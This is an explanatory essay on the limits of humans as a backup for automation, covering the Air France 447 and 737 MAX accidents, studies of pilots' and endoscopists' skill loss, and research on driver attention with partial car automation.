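An aircraft in flight cannot stop, so its fail-safe response is to hand control to the pilots. When the autopilot lacks reliable data, it usually sounds an alarm and disconnects. Unlike a driver whose car fails to detect an obstacle and gives no warning, the pilots learn at once that something is wrong. But they may not know what it is, and they have to fly the aircraft while they find out.

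On Air France flight 447 in 2009, the automation disconnected and the aircraft was out of control within about a minute. In the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes of 2018 and 2019, the pilots were already flying by hand when an automatic system began to push the nose down. Boeing had counted on the pilots to stop it.

### How Air France 447 went from level flight to a stall

The Airbus A330 left Rio de Janeiro for Paris on 31 May 2009 with 228 people on board, all of whom died. BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012) reconstructs the flight from recorders that searchers recovered from the Atlantic 23 months later.

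The aircraft measured its airspeed with Pitot probes, tubes that face into the oncoming air. Its computers compared the pressure inside each tube with the pressure of the surrounding air. They took three such measurements and ignored any one that disagreed with the other two. But in high cloud near the equator, ice crystals probably blocked all three probes within a few seconds. Comparing measurements cannot correct a common-cause failure, in which the same problem affects all of them. Ice blockages like these usually clear by themselves in a minute or two.

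The autopilot disconnected, and then the automatic control of engine thrust did too. The flight-control computers, which turn the pilot's stick movements into movements of the control surfaces, also switched from one set of rules, "normal law", to another, "alternate law". In normal law, the computers prevent a stall, in which the wing meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, even if the pilot pulls the stick all the way back. Alternate law lacks this protection and gives the pilot only a warning.

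The captain had left the cockpit for a rest eight minutes earlier. The copilot at the controls was 32 and had 2,936 flying hours, while the copilot beside him had 6,547.

| Time after disconnection | The aircraft | The pilots |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The autopilot disconnects and the aircraft starts to roll to the right | An alarm sounds, and the copilot on the right takes the controls and raises the nose |
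| 5 to 8 seconds | The nose is rising quickly | They hear two brief stall warnings |
| 11 seconds | It is starting to climb | The other copilot says "we've lost the speeds" |
| 31 seconds | It is near 37,000 feet, 2,000 above its cruising height | The speed on the left-hand display becomes correct again |
| 46 seconds | It is still climbing | A continuous stall warning begins, and the copilot sets full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
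| About 1 minute | It reaches about 38,000 feet and then starts to fall | The three displayed speeds agree again, at 185 knots |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | It is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute | The captain returns, and the warning stops a few seconds later |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | It hits the sea | Nobody has identified the stall |

The pilots needed to do very little. BEA's simulation indicates that if the copilot had not touched the stick, the aircraft would have rolled gradually to the left, but its pitch and altitude would hardly have changed. The procedure for unreliable airspeed was to switch off the remaining automation, set a pitch and thrust known to keep the aircraft level, and then work out which instruments were wrong. Instead, the copilot raised the nose to 11° in ten seconds, and the aircraft was soon climbing at up to 7,000 feet a minute.

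A climb like this uses up speed. If thrust just balances drag, an aircraft that climbs by a height *h* slows from *v* to

√(*v*² − 2*gh*)

where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. At 461 knots, a typical true airspeed for an A330 at that height, a climb of 3,000 feet costs about 80 knots. Flight 447 lost more, because its thrust was at first too low even for level flight. The other copilot noticed the climb and asked his colleague several times to go down. He lowered the nose, but not enough to stop climbing.

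BEA finds the pilot's first overreaction fairly easy to understand, but could not establish why he kept pulling back. The blocked probes had also corrupted the altitude reading, which dropped by about 300 feet and made it look as if the aircraft was descending. He had wanted to climb above the cloud for half an hour, and was anxious about the weather ahead.

### A stall warning that stopped when the stall got worse

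The stall warning, a synthetic voice repeating "stall" and a noise like a cricket, was correct whenever it sounded. It sounded continuously for 54 seconds, starting 46 seconds after the autopilot disconnected. Neither copilot clearly referred to it.

The first two stall warnings lasted a second or less. They should have lasted longer, but the false speed readings probably raised the angle at which the computers triggered them. Crews on other flights had often dismissed such short warnings as spurious. An altitude alert had also sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began. BEA cites research in which a heavy workload made people disregard sounds that conflicted with what they saw, although people generally detect sounds well in the laboratory.

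The stall also made the aircraft shake. The copilots' theoretical training had linked this buffeting to both stalling and flying too fast, although on an A330 it occurs only near a stall. The messages on the central display included a maximum speed but no minimum. Fifty-one seconds after the continuous warning began, the copilot at the controls said he had the impression that they "had speed", and reduced thrust to idle.

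About three seconds later the warning stopped, because of a rule meant to prevent false alarms. When all the measured speeds fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the readings from the airflow-angle sensors, which the stall warning needed. The aircraft was so deeply stalled that its measured speeds had dropped below this limit. When the copilot correctly lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. At least twice he responded by raising the nose, and the warning stopped. Metrorail's rule for deleting ghost trains was similarly meant to filter out a nuisance but also filtered out a real danger.

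When the captain returned, a warning was sounding intermittently and his two colleagues could not explain what had happened. The BEA thinks it was probably too late to recover by then.

### What the crew had trained for

Both copilots had practised flying with unreliable airspeed in a simulator within the previous six months. But the exercise simulated a failure shortly after take-off, and some Air France pilots said it produced no warning messages. The crew of flight 447 received many messages, but none indicated that the measured speeds were inconsistent.

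Neither copilot had trained to fly by hand at cruising altitude, which is a separate problem from the gradual loss of manual skill. Their stall training was at low altitude, where they expected the warning and knew in advance what to do. In cruise, the wing's angle to the airflow is only about 1.5° below the angle that triggers the warning, so turbulence alone can set it off.

BEA examined 13 other A330 and A340 flights that lost reliable airspeed in cruise. All 13 crews stayed in control, and apart from deliberate descents, their altitude varied by no more than about a thousand feet. BEA found no sign that any of them had applied the memorised steps of the procedure for unreliable airspeed, and four did not recognise the problem. Most crews held a normal cruising attitude or descended. Failing to use the procedure was therefore common, and flight 447 differed from these flights in its sustained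 climb.

Crews had coped safely, which may be why Air France, Airbus and the regulators concentrated on replacing the probes and did not notice that crews were not using the procedure. Air France replaced the probes on the first of its aircraft on 30 May 2009, the day before flight 447 took off.

The BEA concluded that the safety model expected a crew to stabilise the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. On flight 447, trying to understand the fault interfered with flying the aircraft, and the unstable flight path made the fault harder to understand. Both steps depended on the same two people's attention, so they were not separate safeguards.

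### What Boeing assumed that pilots would do

The 737 MAX's engines are larger than the previous 737's and tend to push the nose up when the wing is already at a steep angle to the airflow. Boeing countered this with software called MCAS, which moves the horizontal tail to bring the nose down.

The NTSB's *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a set of recommendations from September 2019, explains how MCAS worked. It operated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. A high reading from either of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors could activate it. The pilots could stop it with the trim switches on the control wheel, which adjust the tail. But if the reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later.

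Boeing had considered what would happen if MCAS moved the tail by mistake. It assumed that the pilots would recognise the problem from the moving trim wheel, the change in flight path or the extra force on the control column, and would counter it immediately, without exceptional skill or strength. Boeing also assumed that if the movement continued, they would treat it as a runaway stabiliser and follow a memorised procedure: hold the column firmly, set two cutout switches to disconnect the electric trim, and trim the tail by hand.

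On this basis, Boeing classed the hazard as "major", which is less severe than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A hazard's class determines how strict the equipment, procedure and training requirements are, so a favourable assumption about pilots can lead to weaker safeguards in the aircraft. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to make such assumptions.

Boeing also had pilots test the hazard in a simulator, but the simulation included only the tail's movement, not the faulty sensor that could cause it. The pilots therefore faced none of the other warnings that such a sensor would set off.

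### What the 737 MAX crews faced

On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, the left sensor read about 20° higher than the right. As the aircraft lifted off, the captain's control column began to shake, warning of a stall. Other alerts showed that the left and right airspeed and altitude readings disagreed. MCAS activated only after the crew had retracted the flaps. It then pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The crew countered each command until the last few, which they did not fully correct.

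A different crew had experienced the same fault on the aircraft's previous flight. After several nose-down commands, the captain used the cutout switches to turn off the electric trim. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he switched the trim off again. The crew trimmed by hand for the rest of the flight and landed safely. The Indonesian investigators' *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (KNKT, 2019) found that the fault went uncorrected after an incomplete entry in the aircraft's records.

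That flight shows that pilots could handle the fault, but not that they would do so immediately. MCAS may have been hard to recognise as a runaway because it paused whenever the pilots corrected it. The pilots had also received no warning about this kind of malfunction. KNKT describes MCAS as undisclosed, and Euronews (2019) reports that investigators found nobody had told the pilots how to respond quickly.

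On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 on 10 March 2019, the left sensor read 59° higher than the right. The captain only partly corrected the first nose-down command. He fully countered the second, but the aircraft was still out of trim when the crew used the cutout switches, so they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the recorder registered two brief electric trim commands, which suggests they had turned the electric trim back on. MCAS activated again five seconds later, and the aircraft dived into the ground, killing all 157 people on board.

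The crews on the three flights responded differently, and none responded as Boeing had assumed. NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt blamed a gap between those assumptions and the experience of pilots who faced several alarms at once, according to the Flight Safety Foundation.

### What changed, and what investigators still dispute

Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a change to the flight manual that added the signs of a false sensor reading and an instruction to use the cutout switches and leave them off. These written instructions were not enough to prevent the Ethiopian crash four months later.

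Boeing then changed MCAS. In a statement on the Indonesian report, it said the system would now activate only if both sensors agreed, would respond only once to a false reading, and would never push the nose down harder than a pilot could counter with the column. Boeing also updated its manuals and training. The FAA let the aircraft carry passengers again in November 2020 and required its pilots to train in a simulator first.

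The NTSB wanted wider changes to certification. It recommended that manufacturers consider every alert a failure could trigger before assuming that pilots will respond promptly and correctly, and that the FAA develop methods for checking such assumptions. It also wanted cockpit systems that help pilots identify the most urgent action. After flight 447, BEA had similarly recommended that the European regulator study a dedicated warning for this kind of fault. BEA rated the regulator's response "partially adequate" and closed the recommendation in February 2019, a month before the Ethiopian crash.

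How much the crews contributed remains unsettled. The Indonesian investigators listed nine contributing factors. According to Molloy's summary in *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019), they thought Boeing had set off the sequence but was not its only cause. The Ethiopian investigators concluded that MCAS alone had made flight 302 unrecoverable, according to AVweb's *NTSB Challenges Ethiopian Aviation Authority On Max Crash Final Report*. The NTSB objected that the crew's response, their handling of engine thrust and the airline's training had also been critical, and it published further comments on the findings (NTSB, 2023).

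BEA (2023) accepted the Ethiopian conclusions about MCAS but wanted more analysis of what the crew did between the sensor's failure and the first MCAS command. Some people involved in the investigation thought the pilots' performance mattered more than the design, according to Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues*.

These criticisms may be right, but they do not justify Boeing's safety assessment, because an assessment has to be valid for the crews who will actually fly the aircraft. If the airline's training was poor, an immediate and correct response was even less likely.

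### Startle, situation awareness and mode confusion

Startle is an involuntary reaction to a sudden event that briefly disrupts thinking and careful movement. It fits the first seconds after flight 447's autopilot disconnected, when the copilot moved the stick side to side and pulled back hard. BEA describes a similar reaction on a 2003 flight by the airline TAM, when both pilots raised the nose after the autopilot disconnected. They lowered it when the stall warning sounded, and the aircraft stayed within 600 feet of its original altitude. Startle is a weaker explanation for flight 447's minute-long climb, or for the actions of a Lion Air crew that had already countered the same command many times.

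Situation awareness covers a longer period. The researcher Mica Endsley divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean together, and predicting what will happen next. The copilots of flight 447 perceived within 11 seconds that they had lost their airspeed readings. They did not connect this with the procedure they had practised, or predict that the climb would slow the aircraft so much.

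The levels are useful because they call for different remedies. A louder alarm helps only with perception. A message that names the fault would help pilots understand it, and training in high-altitude flight would help them predict its effects. But investigators who conclude that a crew "lost situation awareness" still have to explain why, including what the instruments showed and what the crew had learned.

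Mode confusion, which Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied in highly automated cockpits, occurs when a pilot believes the automation is in one mode but it is in another. This may have occurred on Flight 447. One copilot read out the change to alternate law, but the copilot at the controls may not have realized that the aircraft could now stall.

He may also have misread the flight director, a pair of bars on the main display that guide the pilot's steering. The bars disappeared when the speed readings failed and came back when two of the readings agreed. They had been guiding him to hold the cruising altitude, but after the failure they guided him to keep climbing, at first at 6,000 feet a minute and later at 1,400. Only a small text display showed the change of mode, and neither pilot mentioned it. BEA thinks that he may have followed the bars believing they would keep him level, and that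 they made the stall warning seem less credible. The procedure he did not use called for switching them off.

The Lion Air pilots had a more basic problem. Nobody can keep track of the mode of a system they have never heard of.

### Do these accidents count against automation?

Airlines now have roughly one fatal accident for every several million flights, and the accidents that automation prevents never appear in investigation reports. Flight 447 is evidence of automation's benefit, because if the aircraft had stayed in normal law, the copilot could have pulled back just as hard without stalling it.

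Accident figures also leave out the failures that pilots put right, such as the fault on the earlier Lion Air flight. A low accident rate does not show that pilots are a reliable backup, because it also depends on how often they have to take over. If a difficult handover occurred once in a million flights and crews failed one time in ten, there would be one crash in ten million flights, which would barely affect the accident rate.

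The 13 successful recoveries are encouraging but do not rule out a failure rate that high. If each crew had a one-in-ten chance of losing control, all 13 would still recover about 25 per cent of the time (0.9¹³). The flights are also not a random sample, because BEA chose ones for which it could get data.

Reducing the number of handovers therefore makes sense, as well as training pilots for them. Better probes and a second sensor for MCAS reduce handovers without relying on anyone's reactions. Pilots will still have to deal with faults that no designer foresaw, but they are at least professionals who work in pairs. The crew of flight 447 also had 46 seconds before the continuous stall warning began, while a driver in fast traffic may have only a few seconds.

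## Do operators lose the skills they no longer use?

The copilots of Air France 447 had not trained to fly by hand at cruising altitude, so they may never have had that skill. Most airline pilots learn to fly by hand and then spend years watching an autopilot fly. Bainbridge expected their skills to fade, but some skills seem to fade much more than others.

In a 1971 experiment, Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer trained people to fly on instruments and tested them again after four months without flying. The trainees' hand skills had held up surprisingly well, but their cognitive skills had deteriorated significantly. Hand skills include scanning the instruments and making small, smooth corrections with the controls. Cognitive skills include keeping track of the aircraft's position, remembering the next step and working out which instrument is wrong.

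### What 747 pilots had forgotten

Airline pilots fly regularly, but automation does much of the work for them. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. They flew with the autopilot, then by hand with guidance from the flight director, and then by hand without it.

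Only two of the pilots said they ever practised without either aid, yet most flew accurately. As they approached the airport, they strayed more than 300 feet from an assigned altitude in 5 of 48 cases without the aids, compared with 1 of 48 on autopilot. The difference was not statistically significant.

The pilots did worse when they had to navigate by radio beacons instead of the flight computer, which tracks the aircraft's position and moves on to each new leg of the route automatically. All of them had learned to use beacons, but none still practised. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it, but they struggled to keep track of the procedure. Only one pilot completed the exercise without an error. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing.

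Casner and colleagues also switched off the automatic fault warnings and made some instruments give false readings. The table shows how many of the 16 pilots responded in each way.

| Fault | Said something was wrong | Checked other instruments | Diagnosed the fault | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One altimeter lagged | 16 | 11 | 13 | 12 strayed more than 300 feet |
| One heading indicator was wrong | 15 | 10 | 9 | 6 strayed from their heading |
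| All airspeed readings were wrong | 16 | 15 | 15 | 15 came close enough to a stall to trigger the warning |

The pilots were good at noticing a problem but slower to prevent its consequences. At the first stall warning, 14 correctly lowered the nose, but only five added thrust. Half of the pilots had at most two stall warnings, and the rest had between 4 and 13.

Pilots whose minds wandered more often during the session made more navigation errors and had more stall warnings. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots lose their cognitive skills if they let their thoughts drift instead of following what the automation is doing. This is plausible, but inattentive pilots might make more errors even if they had never used automation. Nobody had tested these pilots before their years with automation, so we can't tell from the study whether they were once better.

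### How much recent practice matters

Two larger studies found that manual skills also depend on practice. In *The Loss of Manual Flying Skills in Pilots of Highly Automated Airliners*, Ebbatson (2009) had 66 airline pilots fly a Boeing 737 simulator by hand with uneven engine thrust. Examiners rated 78 per cent of the pilots as good and 22 per cent as tolerable but notably weaker, although all of them had just passed a licence check.

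Ebbatson found that the number of approaches pilots had flown by hand in the past month predicted how well they flew, while their total flying hours did not. Recent practice had its clearest link with steady airspeed (a correlation of 0.44). Ebbatson compared recent practice with about 74 measures of performance, so around four would have looked significant by chance. Twelve were significant, which suggests a real effect.

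Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, asked 126 randomly selected short-haul and long-haul pilots at a European airline to fly an approach to Munich without the autopilot or flight director. The long-haul pilots were less accurate. Based on figures in *Stirring the Pot* (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018), a later analysis of the same flights, the long-haul pilots averaged about 11,200 flying hours and the short-haul pilots about 6,800. But the long-haul pilots had made only two to four landings in the previous month, compared with about 16 for the short-haul pilots.

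The two groups also flew different aircraft, the Airbus A340 and A320. Airbus designed them to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft could explain part of the difference.

These results are compatible with those of Casner and colleagues, who counted only large errors, such as a speed more than 10 knots off target. A pilot can become less precise without making an error that large. They also studied only 16 pilots. With a sample that small, a correlation usually has to reach about 0.5 to be statistically significant, so they could easily have missed an effect of the size Ebbatson found. Hand-flying skills probably do decline without practice, but pilots seem to become less precise before they lose control of the aircraft.

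### Did AI make endoscopists worse?

The best-known recent evidence of skill loss comes from medicine. During a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas before they can become cancerous. Some clinics use AI that marks suspected growths on the screen. A standard measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

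*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI was switched on or off according to the date, so the doctors still did many examinations without it. In examinations without AI, the detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent in the three months before the AI was introduced (226 of 795) to 22.4 per cent in the three months after (145 of 648). The 95 per cent confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points.

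This was an observational study, and the AI was not the only thing that changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for differences in the patients' age and sex, but they had no data on how long the doctors spent inspecting each bowel. If they hurried because they were busier, the doctors might have found less even if AI had never been introduced.

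In examinations with AI, the detection rate was 25.3 per cent, also below the original 28.4 per cent, although the difference was not statistically significant. Either the doctors' performance had declined too much for AI to make up for it, or the later patients had fewer adenomas.

A true loss of skill within three months would also be surprising in doctors who averaged 27.6 years of experience. A change in attention is more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors who get used to AI may become less focused without it.

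In a letter under the same title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) argue that doctors may simply have shifted their effort to other parts of the examination. They consider this harmless unless hospitals fail to preserve the skills that doctors need when the AI is unavailable or wrong. In a reply, the Polish researchers described their study as a source of hypotheses rather than definitive conclusions.

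A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after a period with AI. They measured how often the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. The six experienced doctors did so in 28.3 per cent of examinations before AI and 27.2 per cent afterwards. For the seven less experienced doctors, the rate was 31.9 per cent before, 39.5 per cent with AI and 36.3 per cent afterwards. The last rate did not differ significantly from the first once Pedersen and colleagues allowed for differences between patients.

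The two studies do not necessarily conflict. The Polish doctors were still switching between working with and without AI, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it, so the decline in Poland could have been real but temporary. The Norwegian measure also excludes small polyps, which the Polish doctors may have missed, since their detection of advanced adenomas per examination did not fall. Nor does the Norwegian result rule out a moderate loss, because its confidence interval means the experienced doctors' rate could have fallen to about 23 per cent.

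*Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura, Kudo and colleagues, 2025) found no decline in doctors' unaided detection of adenomas over three years at a single centre in Japan. Pedersen and colleagues caution that doctors may improve with experience over such a long period, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

### Skills that people never acquire

Casner and colleagues warn that their reassuring result for hand-flying skills applies only to pilots who had already mastered them. If airlines spent less time teaching new pilots to fly by hand, those pilots might have little skill to retain.

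The evidence from medicine is more encouraging, but it is thin. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) reports that doctors who trained with AI later did better on measures of quality, but it covered only six doctors. The less experienced doctors in Norway also showed no loss, though each had done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial. AI that points out a polyp may teach a beginner what to look for, whereas an autopilot gives a beginner less to learn from because it makes the correction itself.

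### What this suggests about drivers

Studies of pilots and doctors can only suggest what to expect in drivers. Ordinary steering is probably the skill least at risk. A driver who lets the car steer for half of her 10,000 miles a year still steers for the other 5,000, so she practises steering far more regularly than a long-haul pilot practises landing. She gets little practice at swerving or braking hard at motorway speed, but most drivers have never practised either anyway.

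Hazard perception may be more vulnerable. A driver watching for a child to step out from behind a van is searching for something rare, like a doctor looking for adenomas. If the decline in Poland was a temporary change in attention, the equivalent risk for a driver would come just after she leaves the motorway and takes over in town, or when she borrows a car without automation.

Confidence can change separately from skill. In Ebbatson's study, 77 per cent of the pilots thought that automation had weakened their manual flying, although examiners rated most of them as good. A driver who loses confidence may leave more of the difficult driving to the car and get even less practice, while one who stays confident as her skills fade will see no reason to practise.

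New drivers are most at risk, because they are still learning to anticipate what other people will do. If a car handles most of their motorway driving from the time they pass their test, they may get little practice at joining fast traffic or judging gaps themselves.

None of these studies shows how ten years of using automation affects a person's driving skills. The three pilot studies did not follow the same people over time, and the Norwegian and Japanese endoscopy studies each lasted less than four years. To find out, researchers would have to test drivers in a car without automation, once before they first use it and then every few years, and compare them with similar drivers who never use it.

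### Can practice keep skills alive?

Aviation authorities already recommend regular manual flying. The FAA's circular *Flightpath Management* (2022), which is still in force, gives airlines guidance on flying by hand, managing automation and monitoring the aircraft. bLizZuE, posting in the pilots' forum discussion *AC 120-123*, says the circular encourages pilots to fly entire departures and arrivals by hand at least periodically. The FAA (2022) also issued a safety alert asking airlines to include its advice on manual flying in their policies, training and checks. *Manual Flight Operations*, a safety advisory from the UN's aviation agency, ICAO, cites a survey whose 5,650 respondents favoured similar training, but their opinions cannot show that the training works.

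The studies of recent practice support this advice but don't prove it. Ebbatson notes that pilots may choose how often to fly by hand. Those who fly well may do it more because they enjoy it, so skill could lead to practice as well as result from it. An airline could test this by randomly assigning extra manual flying to some of its pilots.

The kind of practice also matters. In the study by Casner and colleagues, 11 of the 16 pilots at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off and the flight director on. This exercises manual control, but the flight director still calculates which corrections to make. To practise the thinking, a pilot also has to turn off the flight director and navigate without the computer's map. This raises the workload and the risk of error, so it is unsuitable in busy airspace or bad weather.

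Van de Sande and colleagues recommend something similar for doctors: scheduled periods with the AI off, and separate records of performance with and without it. The records are a good idea because they could reveal a decline early. The case for scheduled periods is weaker. The Polish doctors were already doing nearly half of their examinations without AI, and if AI did cause their detection rate to fall, that much unaided work did not prevent it.

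Simulators let people practise emergencies safely, and Casner and colleagues cite evidence that even computer-based ones can help maintain cognitive skills. But seven of their 16 pilots had at least sometimes practised dealing with puzzling instrument readings in their airline's refresher training, and they handled the three faults no better than the rest. With so few pilots, the comparison could have missed a real benefit. Or the training may not have helped because, as Casner and colleagues suggest, airlines rehearse a few familiar failures and pilots learn those instead of a general method.

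Pilots can't rehearse a fault that nobody has foreseen, but instructors can vary the faults in training and introduce them without warning, so that pilots have to diagnose the problem instead of recalling an answer. Instructors can also drill responses that are useful before the pilot knows the cause, such as holding a safe pitch and thrust and then comparing instruments.

Even pilots who habitually check a second instrument have to catch errors quickly. When the altimeter lagged, all five pilots who did not check another altimeter strayed from their altitude, but so did seven of the 11 who did. Trainers should therefore measure how soon a pilot makes the check and acts on it, as well as whether she remembers to check.

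## Are drivers of partially automated cars less attentive, and do they crash more?

Steering by hand makes a driver look at the road. If she looks down for a few seconds on a motorway, the car starts to drift, and she has to correct it when she looks up. At Level 2, the car corrects its own steering, so it usually stays in its lane even if she stops watching.

In *The Challenges of Partially Automated Driving*, Norman (2016) summarises an argument he made with Ed Hutchins and Steve Casner that partial automation gives drivers a false sense of security. He adds that automation is most dangerous when it does most of a job but not all of it. In 2014, about one person died for every 100 million miles that Americans drove, so a driver could neglect the road for years before it mattered. But a driver who suddenly needs to act may have little time, because a car at 60 mph covers about 90 feet every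 second.

Researchers have filmed drivers of partially automated cars on ordinary journeys to see whether they pay less attention. Whether they crash more is harder to establish, because a car that prevents many mistakes could make up for an inattentive driver.

### Where drivers look with Autopilot on

Gaspar and Carney (2019), in *The Effect of Partial Automation on Driver Attention*, filmed ten people who commuted in a Tesla Model S for a week and could use Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system, as much as they felt comfortable with. The drivers spent 74 per cent of their time looking at the road ahead and 13 per cent looking at the instrument panel. With Autopilot on, their single glances were longer, and so were their longest spells of looking away from the road.

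Long glances away from the road matter even if the average share of time spent watching it stays the same. A driver who looks away for one second in every four and one who looks away for 15 seconds straight in every minute both watch the road 75 per cent of the time. At 70 mph, the second driver's car travels about 1,500 feet during each glance.

*A model for naturalistic glance behavior around Tesla Autopilot disengagements* (Morando et al., 2021) is based on 290 occasions when drivers switched Autopilot off in routine motorway driving. Drivers looked away from the road for longer with Autopilot on. Most of these glances went down or to the centre of the dashboard and had nothing to do with driving, and 22 per cent of them lasted more than two seconds. Glances away from the road that helped with driving were rarer with Autopilot on.

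This change seems to start at once. In *Visual attention and steering wheel control*, a study of 16 Tesla owners, drivers looked down more as soon as they engaged Autopilot, and the proportion of hands-free driving rose by 32 per cent. Boredom is a poor explanation, because Mackworth's participants took minutes to become less vigilant. The owners may have decided that the car needed less watching, or they may have switched Autopilot on partly because they already wanted to look at something else.

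*Evaluating driver eye glance behavior and secondary task engagement* also found that a group of 19 drivers in Virginia looked away from the road more and were more likely to browse on their phones when their assistance systems were active than when the systems were available but off.

### What changes after a few weeks

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research organisation, worked with MIT to study how drivers' behaviour changes as they gain experience with automation. For *Disengagement from driving when using automation during a 4-week field trial* (Reagan, Teoh and colleagues, 2021), researchers lent ten people a Volvo S90 with Pilot Assist, a Level 2 system. The longer the drivers used Pilot Assist, the more likely they were to handle a phone or take both hands off the wheel. They showed no such trend with adaptive cruise control, which manages only speed and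 the distance to the car ahead.

The size of the change is less certain. IIHS later added a correction to *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) because errors in the video coding had affected the original figures. According to the corrected figures, drivers were more than three times as likely to show signs of disengagement after a month with Pilot Assist as at the start, and 17 times as likely to take both hands off the wheel.

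*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025) added two more groups, for a total of 29 drivers. An earlier version, *Rinse and repeat* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2024), gives the percentage of motorway driving time people spent eating, grooming, holding a phone or doing something else with their hands.

| Group | By hand, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | By hand, weeks 3–4 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 |
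|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 drivers, from the 2021 study) | 12.1 | 5.7 | 16.8 | 18.8 |
| B (10 drivers) | 12.8 | 7.4 | 9.6 | 24.7 |
| C (9 drivers) | 15.2 | 31.8 | 18.7 | 33.7 |

Groups A and B seem to have been careful at first and then relaxed. But in weeks 3 and 4, group B used Pilot Assist on motorways for only 0.6 hours in total, so the 24.7 per cent is about nine minutes of activity. One or two drivers eating lunch could account for most of it. Group A's figure for those weeks comes from a single hour.

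Group C used Pilot Assist for 26 hours, so its figures are more reliable. Its drivers were busy with something else about a third of the time from the beginning. They did more motorway driving than the other groups and had newer software. Their training had emphasised the system's benefits, while the other groups had heard more about its limits. Reagan and colleagues could not separate the effects of these differences. They also recorded what drivers did with their hands, and someone holding a phone or drinking coffee may still be watching the road.

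Drivers also learn how inattentive they can be before a system intervenes. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024) describes a study of 14 people who were new to partial automation and drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. If a sensor in the steering wheel did not detect their hands, the car warned them to nudge the wheel. Together they received 3,858 warnings in about 12,000 miles on Autopilot, or roughly one every three miles.

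Between the first week and the fourth, the rate of reminders rose by 26 per cent, but the rate at which they escalated to more urgent alarms fell by 64 per cent because drivers had learned to respond in time. Around the time of the reminders, drivers also looked away, did other things and took both hands off the wheel more often than before. The number of reminders is only a rough measure of inattention, because drivers had at least one hand on the wheel for about half of them.

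### Do drivers save automation for the easy stretches?

Most of these studies compare automated driving with manual driving, but the drivers chose when to do each. Drivers may switch the automation off when the road gets difficult, and they probably put their phones down then too. The automation would then seem to cause distraction even if it had no effect.

Cooper, Crabtree and colleagues (2023) tested this in *Driver behavior while using Level 2 vehicle automation* by lending each of 30 commuters around Salt Lake City one of five Level 2 cars for six to eight weeks. On one randomly chosen day each week, the commuters had to drive without automation. Analysts coded 297 hours of motorway video, with tape on their monitors to hide whether the automation was on.

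Drivers texted more, did more other non-driving tasks and showed more signs of tiredness with automation on than when they chose to drive by hand. But tiredness and the total amount of non-driving activity did not differ significantly between driving with automation and driving on days when they had to drive by hand. In that comparison, listening to the radio was the only individual activity that was clearly more common with automation.

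The commuters used automation less in heavy traffic, bad weather and roadworks, which probably explains why the two comparisons disagree. If anything, the comparison with manual days should still have made automation look a little worse than it was, because those days included difficult stretches as well as easy ones.

This study by Cooper and colleagues is the best designed of the group, and it weakens the case that automation causes distraction. It does not rule out a moderate effect, because 30 people may be too few to reveal one. It measured drivers' activities and tiredness, but not how long they looked away. Among drivers who received warnings from the car about their hands or eyes, these became more frequent over the weeks, which suggests that their attention did slip.

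The AAA Foundation's *A Multi-Method Approach to Understanding Drivers’ Experiences and Behavior* reports that drivers had a higher mental workload with Level 2 automation than without it, and suggests that they may have been paying more attention to their surroundings. The drivers in this experiment knew that researchers were assessing their driving, so the result may not apply to a routine commute.

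### What the MIT study of Tesla drivers can show

*Human Side of Tesla Autopilot* (2019), a study by Lex Fridman and colleagues at MIT, is the evidence most often cited in Autopilot's favour. The researchers examined 18,928 instances of drivers switching Autopilot off and identified 8,729 "tricky situations" among them. According to *MIT Study*, Rei's summary on the technology site Slashdot, drivers anticipated the problem in 90.6 per cent of these and reacted promptly in another 4.5 per cent. The researchers classed the remaining 4.9 per cent as "other" and found no slow or missed responses.

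Every case began with a driver switching Autopilot off, so the analysis could not include drivers who missed a hazard and left the system on. In most such cases the car would handle the hazard or the hazard would pass, and the data would not show the driver's lapse. The Drive's *MIT Study Showing High “Functional Vigilance” Among Autopilot Users* also argued that the study fell well short of showing that safety concerns were unfounded.

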